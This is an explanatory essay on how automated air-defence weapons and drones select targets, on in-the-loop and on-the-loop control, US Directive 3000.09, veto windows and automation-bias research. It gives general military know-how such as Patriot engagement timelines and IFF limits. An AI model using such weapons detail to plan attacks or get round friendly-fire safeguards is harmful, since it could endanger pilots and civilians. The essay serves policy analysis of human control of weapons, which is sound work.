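# Human approval and human supervision of automated weapons, and the case for suspending automatic fire after an error

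## How automated weapons select targets and fire

In an automated weapon, a computer does some or all of the work between detecting an object and firing at it. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years, mostly to defend ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. The US Navy first deployed its Aegis system in 1983, and the US Army fielded its Patriot air defence system in 1984. Both remain in service in much-revised versions. People choose where to put these weapons, which settings to run and what rules to load, but their role in the last minute or so before a launch varies. In some arrangements an operator must approve each launch, while in others the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. The difference became a public issue after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

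### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to fire at one target and the act of carrying it out. The U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defence operations divides the engagement sequence into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other services use different terms for much the same actions.

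A Patriot battery, for example, has a radar, a group of launchers and a control station with a small crew. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class project at MIT, describes two of the crew's jobs. A tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

The radar first picks up a return from something in the air. At this stage the crew knows only that an object of possible military interest may be there. Software links successive returns into a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, height, speed and heading. The crew and the computer both work from the track, and the crew never sees the object itself. Interference can produce a track when no object is there, and Bertuccelli notes that the crews' simulator training did not cover such false targets.

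The next step is to classify the object as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radars). Patriot's software does this largely from the way the object flies. A wrong label at this step, called a misclassification, can cause harm later in the sequence because the class determines which later checks make sense. For example, a ballistic missile is not expected to reply that it is friendly, so an aircraft misclassified as one loses one of its main protections.

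Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps protect friendly aircraft. An interrogator at the battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but IFF alone cannot establish that an aircraft is an enemy. An aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder has failed, its crew loaded the wrong code, or it is a light civilian aircraft with no transponder.

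The current Western military version, Mode 5, encrypts both question and reply. It also has a last-chance query, "lethal interrogation", which the shooter sends just before firing. A friendly transponder should answer it even when the crew has left the transponder on standby. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), both Patriot and Aegis still needed to improve their use of this query after a large joint exercise in 2013. The armed services planned software fixes, so the finding is weak evidence about equipment in use in 2026. But it shows that a safeguard can be part of the standard for some time before it works properly on the weapons themselves.

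The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) lists other evidence that crews can use: point of origin, visual recognition, electronic emissions and radar techniques that need no cooperation from the target. It also describes procedural identification, in which commanders assign aircraft certain routes, heights and times, and crews presume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. If an aircraft strays, perhaps because of damage or a navigation fault, crews no longer presume it is friendly.

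A fighter pilot has one option that a battery crew lacks. After the loss of American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, a former US Air Force pilot explained the usual order of checks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*: query the transponder, and if no friendly answer comes, go and look. People in a control station on the ground cannot go and look. (The suspected shooter in that case was a piloted fighter, which is a reminder that friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake, does not require automation.)

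Once a track has been identified, the system predicts where and when the threat will land and pairs it with a launcher. Someone must then authorise the shot unless the system is in automatic mode. The launcher receives its data and fires the missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows in its outline of the Patriot decision cycle that the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, and much of what outsiders know about its crews comes from him.

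After firing, the crew assesses the result and fires again if necessary. This sequence, called "shoot-look-shoot," is the Army's preferred textbook pattern for careful firing. When there is too little time to assess the first shot, crews fire two missiles almost together.

### Who may order the shot

Rules of engagement are orders that set when and against what a force may use its weapons. Commanders write them with legal advisers, usually before an operation starts, and change them as it develops. Air defence units also receive a shorter instruction called a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Whether an unanswered IFF query leads to a launch can therefore depend on the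 status in force.

Engagement authority is the authority to decide to fire without asking higher command, and is separate from the rules on what a unit may shoot at. In American practice it starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation. This commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who can delegate it further to regional or sector commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from commit authority, which permits a unit to prepare an engagement, for instance by tracking and targeting an object, but not to fire. They also treat the authority to identify a track as separate. A battery may therefore be allowed to label an object hostile and aim at it, but still need someone else's permission to fire. The unit keeps its right of self-defence throughout.

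The Army manual and the joint doctrine differ in emphasis. The Army manual calls for delegating authority to the lowest level possible, because every call up the chain of command takes time. The joint doctrine allows a senior commander to keep engagement authority while delegating the rest, so that a junior unit does not escalate a conflict by accident. Which approach is right depends on the threat, since a delay of minutes matters less when the object is a lone, distant aircraft than when it is a missile already descending.

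The joint doctrine also states that in a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may have to accept weaker identification, and with it more risk of friendly fire, in order to fire quickly enough that no attacker gets through. The commander has then accepted part of the risk to friendly pilots before any operator or computer makes an error.

Automatic fire pushes this one step further. Whoever switches the mode on exercises engagement authority in advance, over targets that have not yet appeared.

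### Four kinds of system

Area air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis protect a wide zone against many threats at once. Their computers routinely detect, track and classify objects, and the crew chooses how much of the remaining process to automate. An early U.S. Army manual for Patriot units lists separate settings for engagement (automatic or semi-automatic) and identification (automatic or manual). In semi-automatic engagement, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which is known as having a human "in the loop". In automatic engagement, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is known as having a human "on the loop". Because the settings are separate, an operator can approve every shot while relying on the software's identification of the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification saves work in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead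 to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and failure to fire on an enemy.

*The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) reports that operators on Aegis ships select the weapon while software calculates the timing and the intercept point, and that the whole sequence from detection to engagement takes seconds. Crews can also load "doctrine statements", which define in advance what the system will do automatically when a tracked object meets certain conditions. This gives them finer control than Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley describes as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has started.

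Last-ditch guns shoot at whatever the longer-range defences miss. The best known is Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. The US Navy mounts it on ships, and the Army has used it on land. In automatic mode it carries out every step from search to ceasing fire, and it picks out threats by their speed and course. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and holds fire if something friendly comes near. The gun's range is only a couple of kilometres, so an incoming missile is seconds away by the time the gun can shoot.

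Loitering munitions and homing drones fly to the target and explode there. Some automate nearly everything. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives on radar emissions that match its stored list. Many of the drones in the war in Ukraine automate much less. An operator picks the target on a video feed, and software takes over the tracking for the final approach, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, identifies the core problem of autonomous weapons as that their surroundings trigger them, so the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This problem hardly applies to the Ukrainian drones, but it does apply to the Harpy, whose user knows much less at launch about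 what it will strike. An operator can abort an attack by either weapon only if the link is working.

Target-recommendation software, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, searches imagery and other intelligence, flags possible targets, and may suggest a weapon for each. It automates detection and much of classification, but people authorise the attacks and separate weapons carry them out. The pressure on human reviewers comes more from the number of targets on the list than from an approaching missile, and they often have minutes or hours to decide, while a Patriot crew has seconds.

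### Why anyone lets a weapon fire by itself

The main reason is the short flight time of ballistic missiles. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the most efficient path to a target at distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. That gives roughly six minutes for 650 km, about the range of the Iraqi Al Hussein, and just under three minutes for 150 km, about the range of the smaller Al Samoud. These estimates are close to Bertuccelli's figures of 6–7 minutes and 3–4 minutes. Because flight time grows with the square root of the distance, a defender four times as far away gets only twice as long.

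Bertuccelli also estimated how long each step takes a Patriot crew. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. Checking the track, its predicted impact point and its identity, the step that depends most on people, takes 10 to 60 seconds. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20, so the crew needs 50 to 100 seconds in total before it can fire. These are a student's round numbers from public sources, but they give a sense of scale. Against one Al Samoud, the crew could fire in time, with little to spare. Against five at once, checked one after another, the checks alone would take from 50 seconds to five minutes, and five minutes is longer than the missiles' flight time.

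Distances in the Persian Gulf are shorter still. Kuwait City is less than 90 km from Iran, and the same formula gives a flight time of about two and a quarter minutes, part of which passes before any radar detects the missile. The headline of The National's *One minute to impact* (2026) refers to Kuwait's position. Crisis Group, a research organisation, quotes a senior US military official who put the reaction time at the northern end of the Gulf at "single digit minutes". *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (2026), from the Washington think tank JINSA, adds that these missiles can come from several directions.

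Attackers know this and plan around it. In April 2024 Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel, and only about nine of the ballistic missiles struck. In its next attack, Iran left out the slower weapons and fired more ballistic missiles, which shortened Israel's warning time, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Warning time can also shrink for reasons outside the defender's control. In NV's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026), a Ukrainian aviation expert explains that Patriot crews use more interceptors when launch warnings from American satellites come late.

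Hawley, one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used Patriot, thinks that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to run directly, and that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass attack. But he objects to where Patriot's automation came from. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a wasted interceptor hardly matters in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets, where radar tracks are far more ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it afterwards.

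The need for speed is a strong argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but a much weaker one against aircraft, which usually leave more time for a check. A commander could sensibly allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require approval for aircraft. But this policy protects pilots only when the software correctly identifies their aircraft, and it sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles.

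A fast threat does not force every defender to use automatic fire. Ukrainian crews regularly face Russian ballistic missiles, but a shortage of interceptors pushed the country's air defence into manual operation in the summer of 2026, according to an expert in РБК-Україна's *Брак ракет до Patriot змусив українську ППО перейти на ручний режим* (2026). When interceptors are scarce, it may be worth taking the extra seconds for a person to decide whether to fire one.

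Anyone who commands such a weapon or writes rules for it has to answer two questions. The first is whether a person must approve each shot or the weapon may fire unless a person stops it. The second is what should change after a wrong shot, given that a battery that has just hit a friendly aircraft may have to face a real missile the same night.

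## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

When a person is in the loop, the weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing, because a person must approve the shot. When a person is on the loop, the weapon fires unless that person stops it. When people are out of the loop, the weapon fires and nobody could have approved or stopped the shot in time. In the last two cases, the shot is an automated engagement, meaning that the machine selects the target and fires without a person approving that shot.

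Suppose a Patriot operator is watching a single fast, descending track and turns away to answer a radio call. In semi-automatic mode the system doesn't fire, so a real ballistic missile would get through. In automatic mode it fires, and if the software has misclassified a friendly jet, the jet's crew may die. Choosing a mode therefore means choosing which mistake to risk when an operator is distracted or unsure, or when the console fails.

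The terms apply to one engagement at a time, so the same weapon can fall under different terms on the same night. An operator can also both approve and veto the same shot, as when a Patriot crew approves a launch and then aborts the missile in flight.

### Where the terms came from

Control engineers use "loop" for a cycle in which a system measures something, decides what to do, acts, and measures the result. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot continue without them. Once computers could run parts of the cycle alone, engineers needed a way to describe the other arrangements, which they developed partly through work on undersea systems.

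Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Human divers were near the limit of safe depth, and no robot of the time could handle an unfamiliar job by itself. The compromise was to let a computer do short stretches of the work while a person supervised. To compare ways of dividing the work, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels. At level one the person does everything. At levels two to four the computer offers options or recommends one, and the person acts. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it tells the person what it has chosen and acts unless the person stops it. From level seven upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it reports afterwards.

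The step from level five to level six moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. The computer does as much of the choosing at both levels, but at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action, instead of waiting for approval. The time the person has to veto matters too. On the 1978 scale, a person at level six hears of the action with plenty of time to stop it. When Sheridan published a revised scale in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, level six allowed only a restricted time to veto, which is much closer to the situation in air defence.

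A single number may not show how the work is divided. Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, so identification can be highly automated while engagement stays at level five. The 2000 version avoids this problem by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Aviation researchers have plainer names for the same two arrangements. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to accept it. Under management by exception, a term from business, it acts unless the pilot objects. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, put both on a scale of pilot control in the 1990s. If a flight computer works out a new route around a storm, a pilot managing by consent has to accept the route before the aircraft turns, while a pilot managing by exception has to notice a bad route and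 reject it. These names are useful because they describe the operator's job, and people fail in different ways when judging every proposal than when watching for the rare bad one.

In its 2009 plan for drones, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", which it explained as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". It also expected artificial intelligence to let machines make some combat decisions with no human input. But monitoring does not always include the power to stop a shot, and someone who can only watch is out of the loop. In one description of Mantis, a German gun system for protecting military bases, the operator merely monitors detection and engagement. Human Rights Watch could not tell from its sources whether the operator could also override the gun.

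*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into the same three classes. It counts a weapon as out of the loop, whatever controls it has, if the operator's supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

Accounts of C-RAM show why this qualification is needed. C-RAM is the land-based version of the Phalanx gun and shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication described an operator certifying the target, which would put a person in the loop. Peter Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, described an operator with half a second to use a veto, which would put a person on the loop at best. Human Rights Watch pointed out that any certification would have to be almost instantaneous. The qualification lets people argue about whether a given operator's supervision is good enough to count, but without it, a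 stop button that nobody has time to press would count as human supervision.

### The American categories

American policy sorts weapons differently. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. Many people believe it requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Human Rights Watch interpreted the first version in much the same way, at least for lethal force, in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

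Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 rewrite of the department's policy, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no such requirement exists. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 version came out, made the same point and added that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the policy. Both are right about the text. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it provides for weapons that fire without anyone approving the shot.

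The 2023 glossary defines three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

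Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human operator" in the 2012 version became "operator" in the current one. This changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The wording may change again. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest update. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week of the deadline, emphasized building human control into the weapons more than redefining them.

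Human Rights Watch matched the loop terms with the directive's categories in its 2013 review. The table does the same for the 2023 categories and adds the older scales.

| If the operator does nothing | Loop term | 1978 level | Aviation term | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon holds its fire | In the loop | 5 | Management by consent | Semi-autonomous |
| The weapon fires, but the operator could have stopped it | On the loop | 6 | Management by exception | Operator-supervised autonomous |
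| The weapon fires, and nobody could have stopped it in time | Out of the loop | 7 to 10 | Autonomous operation | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The loop terms match the directive's terms only approximately. The directive uses "autonomous" for weapons both on the loop and out of the loop, so a reader cannot tell from that word alone whether a person can stop the weapon.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, while the loop test depends on who controls the shot. Under the U.S. Department of Defense definition, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets and even decide when to fire, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The two tests often give the same result, because a weapon that needs someone to select its target will not fire until someone does.

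Some homing missiles may hit something other than the intended target. A crew launches the missile towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and near the end of the flight the missile switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. If a merchant ship has sailed into the seeker's view, the missile may hit it, although nobody approved that attack. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to hit.

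The definition of operator supervision is looser than "on the loop" because it requires only that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which may not mean before the first shot. If a gun fires a burst at the wrong aircraft and misses, and the operator then stops it from firing again, the gun might well qualify as operator-supervised. But if the operator had no chance to prevent the first burst, the operator was out of the loop for that burst and on the loop only for the next one.

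The directive covers only weapon systems, so its scope depends on what counts as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the explosive. The loop test avoids this dispute because it applies to the shot, however many machines took part. If a program picks a target and sends it to a launcher that fires without human approval, the engagement is automated, even if neither machine could have carried it out alone.

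### Hard cases

An operator receives a list of 50 buildings and approves it with one click. None of the strikes would have happened without the click, so the operator is in the loop for all 50. But if the operator had ten minutes to review the list, that left an average of 12 seconds per building. The loop test identifies who had the power to prevent a strike but doesn't measure how well that person used it. Whether 12 seconds is enough depends on how well people perform in that time and on what counts as meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much understanding and judgement an attack requires.

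The label does change if the list changes. If the software replaces one building with another after the click, nobody has approved the new strike. An approval to attack every tank of a certain model has the same problem, since the person approving it has no particular tank in mind. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly counts a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, as a "specific target group" that an operator can select.

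Suppose a commander orders a loitering munition to attack any enemy radar in a 20 km square before 18:00. The commander has approved an area and a period, but nobody has approved an attack on a particular radar, so any strike is an automated engagement. People are on the loop if they can watch and cancel the strike, and out of the loop if they cannot.

The answer becomes less clear as the area and the period shrink. If a scout sees a column of tanks on an otherwise empty road, and a crew fires a missile that will search the next two kilometres of that road two minutes later, it is fair to say that the crew approved an attack on those tanks. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 km in two minutes but 40 km in an hour, so permission lasting an hour would extend to traffic that nobody had seen. A workable rule is that a person has approved the shot only if they identified the particular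 target and had good reason to expect nothing else in its place when the weapon began to search. The directive treats homing missiles in a way that is close to this rule, but it does not specify how likely the weapon must be to find the right target.

The veto window is the time between the system's warning that it will fire and the last moment at which a person can prevent it. Within that time, the operator has to notice the warning, judge whether the shot is wrong, and press the button, and the system has to respond. Bertuccelli estimated that checking a Patriot track takes 10 to 60 seconds, so a two-second window is too short for even the fastest check.

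A short window can still help an operator who already knows of a problem. A crew that expects a friendly helicopter can have a hand on the switch and stop the gun within two seconds. But people are out of the loop for any error that the operator has to discover during the window. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive sets a minimum length for the window.

Having too little time to approve a shot does a different kind of harm from having too little time to veto one. According to Human Rights Watch, the operator of Israel's Iron Dome had to decide almost at once whether to order fire at an incoming rocket. Because that operator was in the loop, being too slow meant that the rocket might land, whereas an operator who is too slow with a veto lets a wrong shot go ahead.

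When a drone loses its radio link, whether a person has approved its shot depends on when the link fails. If an operator has already picked a tank on the video feed and the software is steering the drone towards it, the operator has approved the shot and loses only the chance to abort it.

If the link fails before anyone has picked a target, a drone designed to return home or crash harmlessly still follows the rule of attacking only with approval, but one designed to pick a target itself puts people out of the loop. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous drones from picking their own targets in this situation. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but a drone built to do this would still not meet the definition of semi-autonomous.

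A drone that attacks unless an operator stops it is no longer supervised once its communication link fails. The operator may be pressing the stop button, but the drone receives no signal, just as it would if the operator had no objection. The absence of a stop command can therefore count as consent only while such a command could reach the drone.

**A change of mode during a battle.** A Patriot crew might approve two launches at 21:00, switch to automatic fire as more missiles appear, and let the system launch four more at 21:05. The crew was in the loop for the first two launches and, if it had time to stop them, on the loop for the other four. The U.S. Department of Defense classifies the system as a whole, so a system with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous even while its crew approves every shot. This makes sense for a policy on what the military may build, but after a wrong shot,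 investigators need to know which mode was on. Human Rights Watch also found both modes in accounts of the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun. The gun needed a human command to fire but, according to an engineering journal, also had an automatic mode.

The switch is dangerous because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. An operator who is still checking a doubtful track may believe that waiting is safe when a colleague has just changed the mode and the weapon will now fire unless someone stops it. Designers of undersea robots dealt with a comparable problem in the 1970s. When a person took over from the computer, the control handle and the mechanical arm could be in different positions, so the designers added a transition state to realign them. A weapon crew similarly needs a rule for tracks already on the screen when the mode changes. Suspending automatic fire after an error can involve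 the same switch in the opposite direction, and a crew used to automatic fire may then wait for a launch that will not happen without their approval.

### The objection that there is more than one loop

Critics of the loop terms can fairly ask which loop people mean, because many human decisions shape a shot before it is fired. Engineers decide how the software will recognise a missile, planners choose where to put the battery, and a commander decides when to switch on automatic fire. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that with C-RAM the human takes part "mainly in the initial programming". Before development, U.S. Department of Defense reviewers must verify that a design allows for human judgement in the intended "planning and employment processes", which include much more than the last few seconds before firing.

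The objection is a strong one, because earlier decisions can matter more than the final one. A commander who keeps all friendly aircraft out of a sector for ten minutes and then allows automatic fire there has done a lot to protect pilots. An operator who approves a shot every 12 seconds based on a software label may protect them less, despite being in the loop. Anyone who compared the two weapons only by their loop terms would miss this.

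But these earlier decisions are additional stages of control, and they do not determine who controls the individual shot. If designing a weapon or choosing where to put it were enough to place a human in the loop, then a buried landmine would have a human in the loop, because people designed and laid it. The phrase would then apply to every weapon, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

The individual shot should also be considered separately because some information arrives only after the weapon is on. A pilot may radio that his transponder has failed, or another radar may show the supposed missile turning like an aircraft. By then the engineer and the planner have finished their work, and the commander may be dealing with something else, so only a person who can still withhold approval or use a veto can act on the information. A useful description of a weapon's control therefore covers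 each stage: the engineers set the rule for recognising missiles, the commander allowed automatic fire from 21:00, and the operator had eight seconds to stop each launch.

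## How well people approve and veto

An operator with a veto has to notice, judge and act within the veto window, and an operator who approves shots does much the same mental work. The difference is that the weapon fires on unchecked targets when the operator only has a veto, but holds fire on them when it needs approval.

### The veto-time calculation

Suppose 12 tracks appear at once and an operator has 30 seconds to respond. If each check takes 10 seconds, including noticing the warning and pressing the button, the operator can check three tracks. When the operator is on the loop and can only veto, the weapon fires on the other nine without review. When the operator is in the loop and must approve each engagement, the weapon does not engage those nine, and any real missiles among them get through.

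Suppose one of the 12 is a friendly aircraft and the operator picks tracks to check at random. There is a three in four chance that the friendly aircraft is among the nine nobody checks. If the operator also recognises a friendly aircraft in only eight checks out of ten, the chance that a veto saves it is 3/12 × 0.8, or one in five. If firing requires approval instead, an unchecked friendly aircraft is safe, but on average about eight of the 11 real attackers are not engaged.

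Four operators could check all 12 tracks if they never checked the same one twice. Software could instead put the most doubtful tracks at the top of the list, so that one operator spends the 30 seconds on those. This works only if the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, because a friendly jet labelled as a missile with high confidence would go to the bottom of the list.

In Bertuccelli's estimates, the fastest check of a Patriot track takes 10 seconds, and 30 seconds is a generous window. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) puts the window for Patriot crews in the Iraq war at about 15 seconds, enough for one 10-second check.

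Dividing the window by the checking time also overstates how many tracks an operator can check, because people do not start each check the moment the last one ends. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) used a simulation to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. It included the time drones spend waiting in a queue, waiting for the operator to work out what is happening, and waiting for the operator to notice that a drone needs attention. These delays cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%. Under management by exception, where the drones mostly run themselves, delays in noticing that a drone needed attention still cut the number by 36%. A 36% cut would leave the operator in the example with time for about two tracks.

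Automation can slow people down when they have to check its suggestions. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force laboratory experiments with simulated drones. In one, participants took longer to plan routes when the automation did more of the work, because they stopped to verify suggestions from an aid they knew was imperfect.

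Designers of autonomous ships face a similar problem, which *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes as the window between alert and override. It proposes that the ship make one cautious manoeuvre while the human supervisor on shore works out what is happening. A ship can often slow down or hold its position. The closest equivalent for a weapon is to hold its fire, but then it needs a person's approval to shoot, instead of shooting unless a person vetoes it, and the incoming missile keeps approaching while it waits.

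### Watching for a rare mistake

An operator on the loop may go for weeks without a reason to press the button. The ability to keep watching for a rare signal, which psychologists call vigilance, fades quickly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. A wrong shot by a generally reliable weapon is a similar signal but much rarer, and an operator may see only one in a career.

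*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested how well people detected undersea threats with and without automatic cues that pointed to possible targets. The cues did not improve performance at times of day when participants were alert. Fatigue did not worsen detection with the cues, but it made participants more confident in their false alarms. That confidence is harder for others to notice than a drop in performance, and it gives a tired operator less reason to take a second look.

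Vigilance helps operators notice that something needs their attention. They also need situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who hears an alarm with 15 seconds left may have to work out which aircraft took off in the last ten minutes, which of them reported a broken transponder, and which route they were due to fly home. An operator who has been approving every shot has had to follow at least some of this already.

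*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop terms, distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. An operator with a working stop button still controls the shot but may no longer receive the information needed to decide when to press it.

Operators can also lose the skill of identifying tracks if software does it for them for months. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues list skill loss and complacency among the known costs of heavy automation. Requiring operators to approve each shot doesn't prevent skill loss if they only read the software's label and press the button. The loss would be most apparent when a commander switches automatic fire off and the crew has to judge every track itself.

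Mixing levels of automation also causes problems. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which participants first assigned jobs to drones and then planned the routes. They were faster when the automation did a similar share of both tasks than when it did most of one and little of the other. A follow-up with a heavier workload found signs of "mode errors", in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Patriot also has separate settings for identification and engagement, but the parallel is only suggestive because planning drone routes is very different from air defence.

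### Why approval becomes routine

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. It leads operators to make errors of commission, such as approving a wrong target on the software's advice, and errors of omission, such as letting a wrong shot go ahead because no alarm went off.

Even a conscientious operator can learn from experience to approve everything. Suppose the software is right about 98 targets in 100, and the operator's own quick check is right 90 times in 100, independently of the software. They will disagree on about 12 targets in 100, with the operator wrong on roughly ten of them and the software wrong on roughly two. After a few hundred targets, the operator has good reason to think that most disagreements are the operator's own mistakes. Approving everything produces two errors per 100 targets, while relying on the quick check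 produces ten.

But the operator was there to catch the two wrong targets. An operator who approves everything catches neither, and the weapon performs as it would with no operator. Overruling the software at every disagreement would catch nearly both, but the weapon would then fail to engage about ten real targets. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on whether the two wrong targets are airliners or empty trucks, and a fast check cannot remove it. A check that uses information the software has not used, such as a call to an airfield, would help.

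In a 2006 drone project, Dunlap and colleagues built a system in which software proposed a plan for a group of armed drones and a person accepted it, rejected it or offered another. They tested it with four, six and eight drones. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the operators drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation they killed more non-targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

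More accurate software may make people worse at catching its errors. Lyell and Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The number of wrong shots can still fall. If the software's errors drop from four in 100 to one in 100, and people who used to catch half of them now catch none, one wrong shot gets through instead of two.

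### Experiments with wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on soldiers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

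In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the effect of bad advice because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

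That is encouraging for armed forces, though the reason for the gap is not certain. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training in AI explain it. But the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians did little better than guessing, so it was sensible for them to take advice. The model's adjustment for practice scores suggests, though, that skill does not explain the whole difference.

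Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure probably counts as rejections some trials in which participants were already right, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. The number of trials they analysed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that these trials were not excluded.

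The civilian figures come from an earlier and much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

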